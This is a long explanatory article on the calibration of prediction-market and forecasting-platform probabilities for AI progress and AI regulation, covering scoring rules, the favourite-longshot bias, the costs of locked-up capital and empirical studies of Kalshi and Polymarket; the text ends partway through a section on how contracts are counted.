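# Are crowd and market forecasts of AI progress and AI regulation well calibrated?

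## What would it mean for a forecast of AI progress to be overpriced?

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's opinions about a future event into a single number, usually a probability. On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and readers treat the current price as the probability that it will. On a forecasting platform, people state the probability directly and the platform combines their answers. Both now host questions about artificial intelligence, such as which company will have the strongest model next month, when a machine will match human ability across the board, and whether the United States will enact a safety law. Many readers treat the answers as the best estimates available.

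How much to trust these forecasts depends on their record. If forecasters give each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. A common suspicion is that AI forecasts put too much probability on what the technology will do soon and too little on what governments will do about it.

### Where the numbers come from

Kalshi and Polymarket are the two largest exchanges where people use real money to trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi pairs a buyer of "Yes" with a buyer of "No", who together put up the dollar. In the example in Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, the Yes buyer pays 70 cents and the No buyer pays 30, which Kalshi interprets as a 70% chance that the event will happen. One of Kalshi's AI contracts pays if OpenAI announces by a given date that it has attained artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system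 as capable as a person at most tasks. In about April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a third-party trading page, listed the chances as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

Polymarket keeps an order book of standing offers to buy and sell, and it displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price as the chance of an outcome. If the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest asking price is 40, it displays 37%, although nobody can count on trading at 37 cents. When the gap exceeds ten cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead. A bet on an unlikely outcome can cost much more than the displayed chance implies. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, the range below $1.25 trillion stood at 1.5% while a Yes cost 2.4 cents, over 50% more. For the favourite, at about 66%, a Yes cost 68.3 cents and a No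 37.3, so a trader who bought both would have paid $1.056 for a guaranteed payout of $1. A typical AI question on the exchange asks which company will have the best model at the end of the month. In mid-October 2026 traders gave Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5% and OpenAI under 1%, as 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*.

Little of the trading on these exchanges is about AI. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus wrote in Asterisk (2026) that sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% of Polymarket's. Together the two exchanges handle billions of dollars in trades a month. The AI contracts he found, dozens of them about which lab would lead on a given date, had drawn $25 million in total.

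Manifold works like an exchange, but users trade with play money, called mana, and any user can write a question. The stakes are low, and markets often have few traders. On Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* (2025), a single bet of 500 mana, half of what the site offers a new user, moved the price from 23% to 15%.

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the site publishes the median, giving more weight to recent entries. In a worked example from Metaculus, three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, and the published figure is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the figure drops to 50%, though neither of the others has changed their mind. One of the site's best-known AI questions is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", which users answer with a probability distribution over dates.

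Research groups also run panels. They choose the participants, typically AI researchers or superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments), ask everyone the same questions and report the median answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes a large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

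### Calibration, sharpness and the Brier score

Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the platform's crowd is well calibrated across its whole record, with events it puts at 70% happening roughly 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. If a contract priced at 15% pays out, the price may still have been right, since about fifteen in a hundred such contracts should pay out.

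The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die, which has about a 17% chance of rolling a six. If a scorer simply rewards the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, which amounts to using the gap without squaring it, the honest forecaster averages 0.72 and one who says 5% averages 0.80, so exaggerating raises the score. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty, about 0.139 against 0.153. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

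The table below shows an invented forecaster's answers to ten invented questions, five on what AI can do and five on what governments do about AI.

| | Class | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | A model reaches 90% on a coding test | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | Capability | A system wins gold at a mathematics contest | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | Capability | A robot folds a basket of laundry unaided | 80% | No | 0.64 |
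| 4 | Capability | An AI team beats the world champions at a new game | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 5 | Capability | An AI-written novel reaches a prize shortlist | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 6 | Governance | A state passes an AI transparency bill | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 7 | Governance | A regulator issues its AI guidance on time | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 8 | Governance | A parliament bans one kind of AI product | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
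| 9 | Governance | Two governments sign an AI treaty | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 10 | Governance | A national licensing law takes effect | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Four of the five events the forecaster put at 80% happened, and so did one of the five she put at 20%, so her calibration is perfect. The squared gaps between her ten forecasts and the outcomes add up to 1.60, so her Brier score, which is their average, is 0.16.

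Suppose a colleague had given all ten events a 50% chance. Five of the ten happened, so his calibration is also perfect, but his score is 0.25 and his forecasts are useless to anyone who has to tell likely events from unlikely ones. He lacks sharpness, the willingness to move away from 50%. More sharpness is not always better, though. Someone who had said 95% and 5% where the first forecaster said 80% and 20% would have scored worse, at 0.18, because the two misses would have added more to her score than the eight hits took off.

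A middling Brier score can therefore mean bad judgement or hard questions. If an event's true chance is 50%, even the best possible forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.25. Metaculus defended its score of 0.207 on AI questions by pointing out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a worse score on events with a true chance between 30% and 70%. Picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

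The table also shows opposite errors on capability and governance questions, which matter more for AI. On the capability questions the average forecast was 56%, but only two of the five events (40%) happened. On the governance questions the average was 44%, and three of the five (60%) happened. The forecaster was sixteen points too high on one class and sixteen too low on the other, so the errors cancelled across the whole table. Her Brier score doesn't reveal this because squaring a gap removes its sign, and the score is 0.16 in each half. Finding a bias requires comparing the average forecast with the frequency of Yes in each class, with far more than five questions per class. If the robot had folded its laundry, the capability forecasts would have been slightly too low on average.

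This kind of cancellation could easily go unnoticed in real data. Metaculus's AI questions mix capabilities with legislation, export bans and the funding of laboratories, and the 123 forecasts in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* are just as mixed. Forecasts can have a good overall record on such a collection even if they are consistently too high or consistently too low on one kind of question.

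### The claim under test

The suspicion can now take a form that evidence could contradict. It has two parts:

- Near-term capability questions resolve Yes less often than their prices or crowd forecasts imply. They are overpriced.
- Governance questions resolve Yes more often than their prices or crowd forecasts imply. They are underpriced.

This is a hypothesis, and its two parts are independent. The closest published precedent covers only capabilities. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, summarises a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. There are at least many questions about governance, including the 42 in Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) series.

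The claim that the market "underprices governance timelines" is ambiguous. It may mean that rules will arrive sooner than prices imply, or that they will take longer than forecasters expect. The two meanings call for opposite bets. In late June 2026, the forecast on AI Digest put the chance that the United States would enact an AI safety law or order by December at 16%. If rules come sooner than priced, more than 16% of questions like that one should resolve Yes, and a buyer of Yes makes money over time. If rules come later than forecasters expect, fewer than 16% should resolve Yes, and the contract is overpriced, as the capability contracts are supposed to be.

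From here on, the default meaning is that rules arrive sooner than priced, because the two halves of the claim point in different directions only under that meaning. The rival reading remains possible, and a record of delayed legislation would support it and refute the default. Question wording also matters, because a question on whether a government will postpone a rule resolves Yes when regulation is late. If low-priced postponement contracts repeatedly paid out, that would support the rival reading, even though governance questions had resolved Yes more often than priced.

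Even if AI capability contracts win less often than their prices imply, the cause may not be specific to AI. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied over 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found a favourite–longshot bias, in which cheap contracts win less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often. If most capability contracts are cheap, this bias will make them look overpriced, so the fair comparison is with other contracts at the same price.

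The wording of a contract also limits what can be inferred from its price. Kalshi's AGI contract pays out if OpenAI announces AGI, and traders on Manifold's version argued over a report that the company must first earn $100 billion in profits. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, as Asterisk notes, are settled by Arena, which ranks models by users' votes rather than by scores on set tasks. Even if a price is too high as a forecast of the announcement or the vote, it may be poor evidence that people overrate the technology.

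### Probabilities, dates and levels

Questions on Metaculus generally ask whether an event will happen by a certain date, when an event will happen, or what value some quantity will reach by a certain date, and "too high" means something different for each type.

If forecasters are too optimistic about AI, the probabilities they give for an event happening by a certain date will be too high, and their median dates will be too early. A median date is the one a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. Half of all events should therefore happen before their median dates, and if most happen later, the forecasts were too early. A tally made halfway through will include too many early events, because those resolve first, and so will make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

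The two forms can err in opposite directions even for one forecaster. Suppose that, among many comparable milestones, 10% arrive within a year and half within four years. A forecaster gives each a 20% chance in the first year and a median of six years. Her one-year contracts are overpriced by a factor of two, and her median dates are two years too late. She has spread her probability over too wide a range of dates, so she seems to overrate AI by the first number and underrate it by the second. Rocket Drew paired the two forms in The Information, citing an 11–15% chance on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year and a Manifold market split evenly on whether AGI would come before or after 2036. Even if these markets had used the same definition of AGI, an error in one form would not reveal the direction of an error in the other.

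A series of deadline questions should show how the probability of an event rises with later deadlines, but the forecasts can be inconsistent because different questions attract different forecasters. In AI Digest's June list, the chance of AGI was 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040. These forecasts cannot both be right, since anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040.

An error in forecasting a level, such as a benchmark score, also has to be judged against the starting point. The research group Epoch AI checked forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the median forecast was 88% and the best result was 81%. The starting score was 72%, so forecasters expected a gain of 16 points and the actual gain was 9. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, they underestimated the result, and by a larger margin. The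 same people made both forecasts for the same year, so general optimism or pessimism about AI does not explain both errors. An error in a level also does not translate directly into a mispriced contract. A forecaster with a median of 88% would have put both "at least 80%" and "at least 85%" above even odds. The lower threshold would have resolved Yes and the higher one No, so the same overestimate would have looked like good judgement in a record that included only the lower threshold, and bad judgement in one that included only the higher.

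## Why can a market price differ from what traders believe?

A contract's price settles where the money traders want to put on Yes balances the money they want to put on No. How much each trader bets depends on her belief about the event, but also on her wealth, her appetite for risk and what else she could do with the money until the contract resolves. The price can therefore differ widely from the average belief, which can itself be wrong.

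### From beliefs to a price

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out what one can infer from a price if traders care only about expected profit. Such traders spend their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, even if only slightly. At a Yes price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three Yes contracts but only one and a half No contracts, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only if there are twice as many No buyers as Yes buyers. In general, if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders who think the probability of Yes is higher than the price.

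Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. The average is 20%, but the price will be about 29 cents, because about 29% of the traders put the chance above 29%.

Many different spreads of belief can produce the same price. Manski proved that at a price p the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². It is lowest when a share p of the traders put the chance just above p and the rest think the event impossible, so the average is just above p². It is highest when a share p are certain of the event and the rest put the chance just below p, so the average is just below p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p². A price of 50 cents is therefore compatible with average beliefs from 25% to 75%. At 5 cents the range is 0.25% to 9.75%, which is narrower in percentage points, but its top is 39 times its bottom.

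Few people stake everything on a small disagreement with the market price. Two replies to Manski, Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004) and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), therefore considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same. When Yes costs 50 cents, such a trader puts 20% of her wealth on it if she believes the chance is 60%, and 40% if she believes it is 70%. Because her position grows in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price, buyers and sellers balance only when the price equals the average belief, which would be 20 cents in the example above.

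This result holds for any spread of beliefs, symmetric or not, as long as wealth is unrelated to belief. If richer traders are more optimistic, the price, which is a wealth-weighted average of beliefs, is higher than the simple average. He and Treich (2017) proved in *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* that no other utility function shared by all traders guarantees that the price equals the average belief. Symmetry matters when utility isn't logarithmic. Gjerstad found that when beliefs are symmetric, traders who are less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility generally pull the price towards 50%, and more risk-averse traders push it away.

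The gap between a market price and traders' average belief is usually small. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz modeled traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, most prices came within a point of the average belief. The gaps grew as traders disagreed more and as prices approached 0 or 100 cents. Contracts on general AI are prone to larger gaps because informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and many of the contracts have low prices.

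A laboratory experiment casts doubt on how much risk appetite affects prices in practice. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, sorted participants into markets by measured risk aversion and found no significant effect on prices. The trading format did affect prices. They were closer to the average belief under continuous trading, which Kalshi and Polymarket also use, than under a single round of simultaneous orders, when they stayed nearer 50%.

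The economics blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (Marginal Revolution, 2004) called Manski's result a red herring because advocates of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, not that they equal the average belief. Predicting events well is the right test for calibration, but a market passes it only if someone finds it worthwhile to correct a wrong price.

### The cost of locked-up money

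Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and Yes costs 5 cents. A trader can profit from the error by buying No at 95 cents and waiting. No will be worth 99 cents on average in a year, but if the money could earn 4% elsewhere, No is worth only 0.99/1.04 today, or about 95.2 cents. Nobody who knows the true chance has a reason to pay more for No, so a few hopeful buyers can keep Yes at 4.8 cents, nearly five times the 1 cent implied by the true chance.

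The distortion grows with the horizon. The table keeps the true chance at 1% and the interest rate at 4%.

| Time to resolution | Most a No buyer will pay | Price at which Yes can stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 98.7 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 6 months | 97.1 cents | 2.9 cents |
| 1 year | 95.2 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 3 years | 88.0 cents | 12.0 cents |
| 5 years | 81.4 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 10 years | 66.9 cents | 33.1 cents |

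The same arithmetic holds down the price of near-certainties, so an event with a 99% chance can trade at 95 cents for a year. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added the cost of tying up money to Manski's model. In their version, traders whose beliefs are close to the price stay out of the market. More of them stay out on the expensive side, where each contract ties up more money, so the price drifts towards 50%. On the former exchange Intrade, Page and Clemen found a favourite–longshot bias that was stronger when contracts had more than a hundred days to run. Their model also implies that at 4% interest nobody would pay more than about 96 cents for a one-year contract, but some Intrade traders paid more than the model's limit. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to send a message through the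 price.

In deadline contracts, the cost of waiting also falls more heavily on No, which helps to keep Yes expensive. If the event happens early, holders of Yes collect their dollar early, while holders of No always have to wait for the deadline.

Interest on open positions can remove most of this cost. Kalshi introduced it in October 2024 at 4.05%, and now pays 3.5% to eligible users in the United States whose balance averages at least $250 over the month. That is close to the return on a safe deposit. The Kansas Register's *Notice of Investment Rates* (2026) listed the state's one-year rate as 3.54% in February. A trader who would otherwise keep the money in a safe deposit now loses almost nothing by waiting, but one who expects 8% from shares would still pay only about 95 cents for No in the one-year example.

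Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, which stood at 44% in about April 2026, shows how much interest on a position matters. Without interest, a trader buying No at 56 cents would have expected to earn more than a 4% deposit only if they put the chance of an announcement below about 35%. With 3.5% interest, that threshold rises to about 43%. But the rate can change at any time, so a trader can't assume it will last until 2030.

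Polymarket pays 4% a year on only thirteen listed events, all of them about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. Traders in its AI contracts get no such payment, so they bear the full cost of tying up their money. That cost is about a third of a cent for a contract on the best model at the end of the month, but it can be most of the price for a contract on a treaty or general AI several years away.

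Locked-up money can't fully explain the bias. Bürgi and colleagues found the bias in Kalshi contracts within ten days of closing, when a trader gives up about a tenth of a cent in interest per dollar. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) compared groups of Polymarket contracts that tie up different amounts of money. In some groups, a trader can use the same collateral to bet against several rival outcomes. If the cost of collateral caused the bias, buyers of longshots should have lost less in those groups, but they did not.

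### Misjudged odds, gambling and fees

People may overestimate small chances. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi's data, the average belief sits 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. An event with a 5% chance then looks like a 9% chance to the average trader, and one with a 95% chance looks like 91%. No version of the model fitted the data without this small shift. If beliefs were unbiased, people who post offers and wait would have earned their best returns on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them.

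One likely source of such errors is how a question divides the possibilities. Page and Clemen cite psychological research in which people start by giving every listed outcome equal odds, then adjust too little. On a market that asks which of six companies will have the best model, they would start at about 17% for each, which is far too high for the weakest companies. On a yes-or-no question about an AI treaty, they would start at 50%. This error comes from people's judgments rather than from trading, so it can affect Metaculus forecasts too.

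Another old explanation is that some bettors like long odds. A 2-cent contract on AGI by December pays fifty times the stake, and for some people the thrill may be worth a poor expected return. Gjerstad finds this implausible as a general explanation because most people dislike risk, so an exchange would have to attract a very unusual crowd. His model also produces the bias when traders are mildly risk-averse. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the Polymarket accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots later lost about as much per dollar as other longshot buyers. A fixed group of reckless gamblers therefore doesn't seem to cause the bias, though a mild taste for long odds among many traders could.

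Fees explain traders' losses better than they explain prices. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. This came to a third of a cent on both a 5-cent contract and a 95-cent contract, or almost 7% of the stake on the first and less than 0.4% on the second. The fee made longshots a worse purchase, but it was too small to explain why a contract with a 1% chance of paying out would trade at 5 cents. On Polymarket, longshot buyers also lost money in markets without reported fees.

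The split between makers and takers has a larger effect on the displayed price. A maker posts an offer and waits, while a taker accepts one immediately. In the model of Bürgi and colleagues, takers hold more extreme beliefs than makers and accept a worse price to be sure of trading. In their example of a May 2025 inflation market, a taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72. Since buying No at 72 is the same as selling Yes at 28, the last traded price of Yes could be 28 or 32 cents depending on which side the last taker bought, even if no one's opinion had changed. If most takers on an AI contract are enthusiasts buying Yes, the last price will be too high as a summary of what traders believe. Impatience doesn't fully explain the longshot bias, since makers who bought cheap contracts also lost money on both exchanges.

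Prices may also react too little to news. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) shows that this happens when traders can invest only limited amounts, and that the underreaction grows as their initial opinions differ more. A contract on AI reaching a benchmark score would then stay too cheap after a strong new model appears, and a contract on a bill passing would stay too expensive after the bill stalls in committee.

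### When the payout may be worthless

The theory so far assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens. That is reasonable for a question about a coding benchmark, but less so for questions about AI that could transform or end civilisation. In 2021, a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten doubted that the currency of a payout would survive a very rapid AI takeoff. An extra dollar could also be worth little if AI created such abundance that traders already had everything it could buy.

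The effect on the price is easy to calculate. Let q be a trader's probability for the event and v the value to her of a dollar if it happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. For small bets, she is indifferent between Yes and No when the price is

qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If a trader puts the chance of transformative AI at 20% and expects a dollar to be worth half as much once it arrives, she will buy Yes only below 11 cents. If she expects money to be worthless by then, she won't buy Yes at any price. A contract on human extinction should therefore trade near zero whatever traders believe.

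A dollar can also be worth more to a trader if the event happens. Someone who expects AI to take her job might buy Yes as insurance, because that is when she would need the money most. If a dollar would then be worth twice as much to her, she would pay up to 33 cents for the same 20% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that traders don't hedge this way, but some do. In a 2024 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader reported betting on Donald Trump's election because he feared the consequences. Such comments don't show how many traders hedge, so the net effect on AGI contracts could go in either direction. A new law rarely changes what money is worth, but a company that expects a licensing rule to hurt its business might still buy Yes as insurance, which would raise the price of the governance contract.

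Metaculus users stake no money, but they do care about their scores. A note on a Metaculus question about whether the site would still exist in 2030, quoted by a reader on Astral Codex Ten, said that forecasters would earn the most points by answering 99%, whatever the true chance. A site that no longer exists can't deduct points. For the same reason, the best answer for points on a question about human extinction is zero. The formula for traders also applies to forecasters in less extreme cases. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance of AGI, but would care half as much about her score afterwards, does best by entering 11%. In the 2024 discussion, a reply on behalf of Metaculus said that the site encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions, which relies on their goodwill because the scoring doesn't reward them for doing so.

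Long horizons weaken the incentive even when nobody expects a catastrophe. One reader gave up on Metaculus because he didn't care about points he would receive a decade later. Forecasters who feel this way may put little work into distant questions or leave old answers unchanged, which makes the forecast less accurate without biasing it in a predictable direction.

### Which way the errors push AI forecasts

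| Mechanism | Capability prices | Governance prices | Does it affect Metaculus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders stake heavily on small disagreements | Towards 50% | Towards 50% | No |
| Money is locked up until resolution | Towards 50%, more so for distant deadlines | Towards 50%, more so for distant deadlines | No |
| People overestimate small chances | Cheap contracts up, expensive ones down | Cheap contracts up, expensive ones down | Yes |
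| Traders enjoy long odds | Cheap contracts up | Cheap contracts up, if laws attract gamblers | No |
| Fees | Little effect | Little effect | No |
| Impatient takers set the last price | Up if enthusiasts are the impatient ones | Up or down | No |
| Prices react too little to news | Too low after an advance, too high after a setback | Too low after a bill advances, too high after it stalls | Only through old forecasts that users leave in place |
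| Winnings or points lose their value | Down, for transformative AI only | Little effect | Yes, through scores |
| Traders buy insurance | Up, if they fear the event | Up, if they fear the rule | No |

Most of these errors depend on a contract's price and horizon, not its subject. A contract on an AI safety law at 16 cents should therefore be overpriced, just like one on a technical milestone at the same price. General market theory predicts that contracts on laws will be underpriced mainly when traders already consider the laws likely. If laws that look unlikely pass more often than their prices imply, another cause, such as a widespread misjudgement of how quickly governments act, must outweigh the usual bias.

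## How accurate are prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, and are technology contracts different?

On both Kalshi and Polymarket, events priced at 80 cents happen far more often than events priced at 20 cents, and prices get closer to the outcome as a contract nears its end. Prices still have systematic errors, and the size of those errors depends on the subject, the time left and how researchers count. None of the large studies of exchange trades separates AI contracts from the rest, but one reports results for technology, which look much like those for politics and culture.

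### How large the errors are

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. Each contract had been open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 in trades. For each one, they took the final price and any available prices at 24-hour intervals over the preceding ten days. Counting both sides of every trade gave them 313,972 prices, and the figure of over 300,000 contracts for their study refers to these prices.

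People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The large losses come from small errors in probability. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, buyers lose 40% of their stake on average. If 95-cent contracts win 98% of the time, buyers gain about 3%. As a forecast, the 5-cent price is only two percentage points too high, though it is still two-thirds higher than the true chance.

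Only 5% of the Kalshi prices were between 41 and 59 cents, and about two-thirds were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe had far more mid-range trades from Polymarket, and the errors on those trades were larger in percentage points than the errors at low prices. Purchases at 35 to 40 cents paid out about six points less often than their prices implied, and purchases at 60 to 65 cents about seven points more often. Below 10 cents, the average error was never much more than half a point. A contract on an AI milestone at 37 cents may therefore be further from the true probability than one at 4 cents, even though the 4-cent contract is the worse bet per dollar.

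AI contracts attract little money, but there is only weak evidence that this makes their prices less reliable than others. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi contracts into fifths by trading volume and found that the bias was strongest in the least-traded fifth but didn't shrink steadily across the other four. On Polymarket, purchases at low prices lost 28.7% in the quarter of the data with the most previous trading, compared with 4% to 7% in the other quarters. More trading in AI contracts would not necessarily make their prices more accurate.

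### Correcting a price for its subject and horizon

An average over a whole exchange hides large differences between subjects. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured them with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, Le estimated the correction that would best turn prices into the frequencies with which contracts paid out:

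log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the price in dollars and q is the corrected probability. p / (1 − p) is the price expressed as odds, so a price of 70 cents becomes odds of 7 to 3.

If the recalibration slope b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if it is below 1, they are too far from it. The intercept a measures whether outcomes lean towards Yes or No. If it is positive, Yes wins more often at every price than the slope alone would imply. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.2, for example, contracts priced at 50 cents pay out 55% of the time.

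The table gives Le's slopes for Kalshi at five of the nine horizons in the study.

| Subject | Under 1 hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
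| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Political prices are the most compressed towards 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolves has odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power of 1.83, the slope for that contract, gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. At the same slope, a price of 10 cents implies a probability of about 2%. In the last hour of a weather contract, where the slope is 0.69, a price of 10 cents implies 18%.

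The 83% figure leaves out the intercept. Le's political intercepts average almost exactly zero, but those for individual groups of trades are typically about 0.2 above or below zero. Including an intercept of that size would change the figure to 79% or 85%.

The choice of contracts matters more. Many contracts last only a few days, so the one-week and one-month columns cover different sets of questions. When Le used only the 2,859 contracts that had traded at every horizon from over a month down to the last day, the political slope was 1.24 between a day and a week before resolution and 1.34 between a week and a month. With those slopes, the 70-cent contract corresponds to a probability of about 75%. The direction of the correction is therefore fairly robust, but its size depends on which contracts are included.

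Bürgi and colleagues found much less compression in politics. They regressed each Yes contract's profit on its price, so a positive coefficient means that expensive contracts did better than cheap ones. The coefficient for politics was 0.022, among the smallest of any category and not statistically distinguishable from zero. They counted a small contract as much as one on a presidential election, whereas Le's slopes in the table give more weight to larger trades. Le found that in politics this weighting alone raises the slope by 0.33 on average. Much of the strong compression may therefore come from big election markets, and a lightly traded contract on a government decision may not show it. Among Le's political subgroups, slopes ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for contracts on the Electoral College and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration.

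Political prices on Polymarket were also compressed, with an average slope of 1.45, but beyond a month the slope was only 1.08, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi. Horizons beyond a month matter most for legislation, and at those horizons Kalshi's prices need a much larger correction than Polymarket's. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in Kalshi's slopes across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is statistical noise, because thousands of trades can depend on a single outcome.

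Sports is the best-calibrated subject, but its calibration varies over a contract's life. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as expiry approached.

Neither Le nor Bürgi and colleagues use a technology category. Le classifies Polymarket contracts on technology launches as "Other", along with those on celebrity events and internet memes. That category makes up 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts in the data, and Le leaves it out of the comparison between exchanges.

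Most of the contracts also run for a much shorter time than a typical question about AI progress. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, 70% of contracts had prices only for their final one or two days, and about 15% had prices for all ten days before the closing day. Their results are a fair guide to a contract on which model will lead a ranking next week, but a poor guide to one on general AI by 2030.

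### Technology contracts on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used data on 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026, which came labeled by category. The Tech category has 3,656 resolved contracts and $260 million of purchases, about 1% of the money spent. For every purchase, they calculated the return before fees that a buyer would have made by holding until the contract resolved. They then compared purchases below 10 cents with purchases at 90 cents or more.

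The table sets Tech beside three other categories, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Category | Resolved contracts | Return below 10 cents, contracts counted equally | Return below 10 cents, all money pooled | Return at 90 cents or more, contracts counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 3,656 | −20.7% (−35.7 to −5.6) | −18.9% (−42.3 to +4.5) | +0.8% |
| Politics | 24,297 | −16.3% (−23.3 to −9.4) | −46.2% (−68.3 to −24.0) | +1.0% |
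| Culture | 14,484 | −26.5% (−35.8 to −17.1) | −18.8% (−43.3 to +5.8) | +0.7% |
| Sports | 309,782 | +2.4% (−0.9 to +5.8) | +18.1% (−74.7 to +110.9) | −0.2% |
| Whole exchange | 591,187 | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) | +0.3% |

When every contract counts equally, Tech has a clear favourite–longshot bias: cheap purchases lost about a fifth of their cost, and expensive ones gained a little. The interval for Tech contains the estimates for both Politics and Culture, so there is no sign that technology contracts are worse or better than those. Sports is the exception, and it supplies over half of all resolved contracts, so the 6.3% loss for the whole exchange is a poor guide to a technology contract.

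Pooling the money gives a similar estimate for Tech, a loss of 18.9%, but the interval now includes zero. Pooling weights each contract by the money spent on it, so a few surprises in popular contracts can change the total. The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for the typical Tech contract than for the typical dollar spent on one. In Politics, the loss is almost three times as large with pooling, because a disproportionate share of the money went into the longshots that did worst.

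A percentage loss is also a poor measure of the error in probability. Suppose that contracts at 1 cent never pay out, while those at 8 cents pay out 10% of the time. Spending the same amount on each loses 37.5% on average, even though the average price is half a percentage point too low. Similarly, across Polymarket as a whole, with contracts counted equally, cheap purchases lost 6.3% but paid out slightly more often than their average price implied. Tech's loss of 20.7% therefore doesn't mean that its cheap contracts were, on average, overpriced by a fifth.

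### Why the way of counting changes the answer

Polymarket often lists several contracts under one event. The event "Which company has the best AI model at the end of the month?" might contain a separate contract for each of eight companies. A researcher can count this event as eight results or as one.

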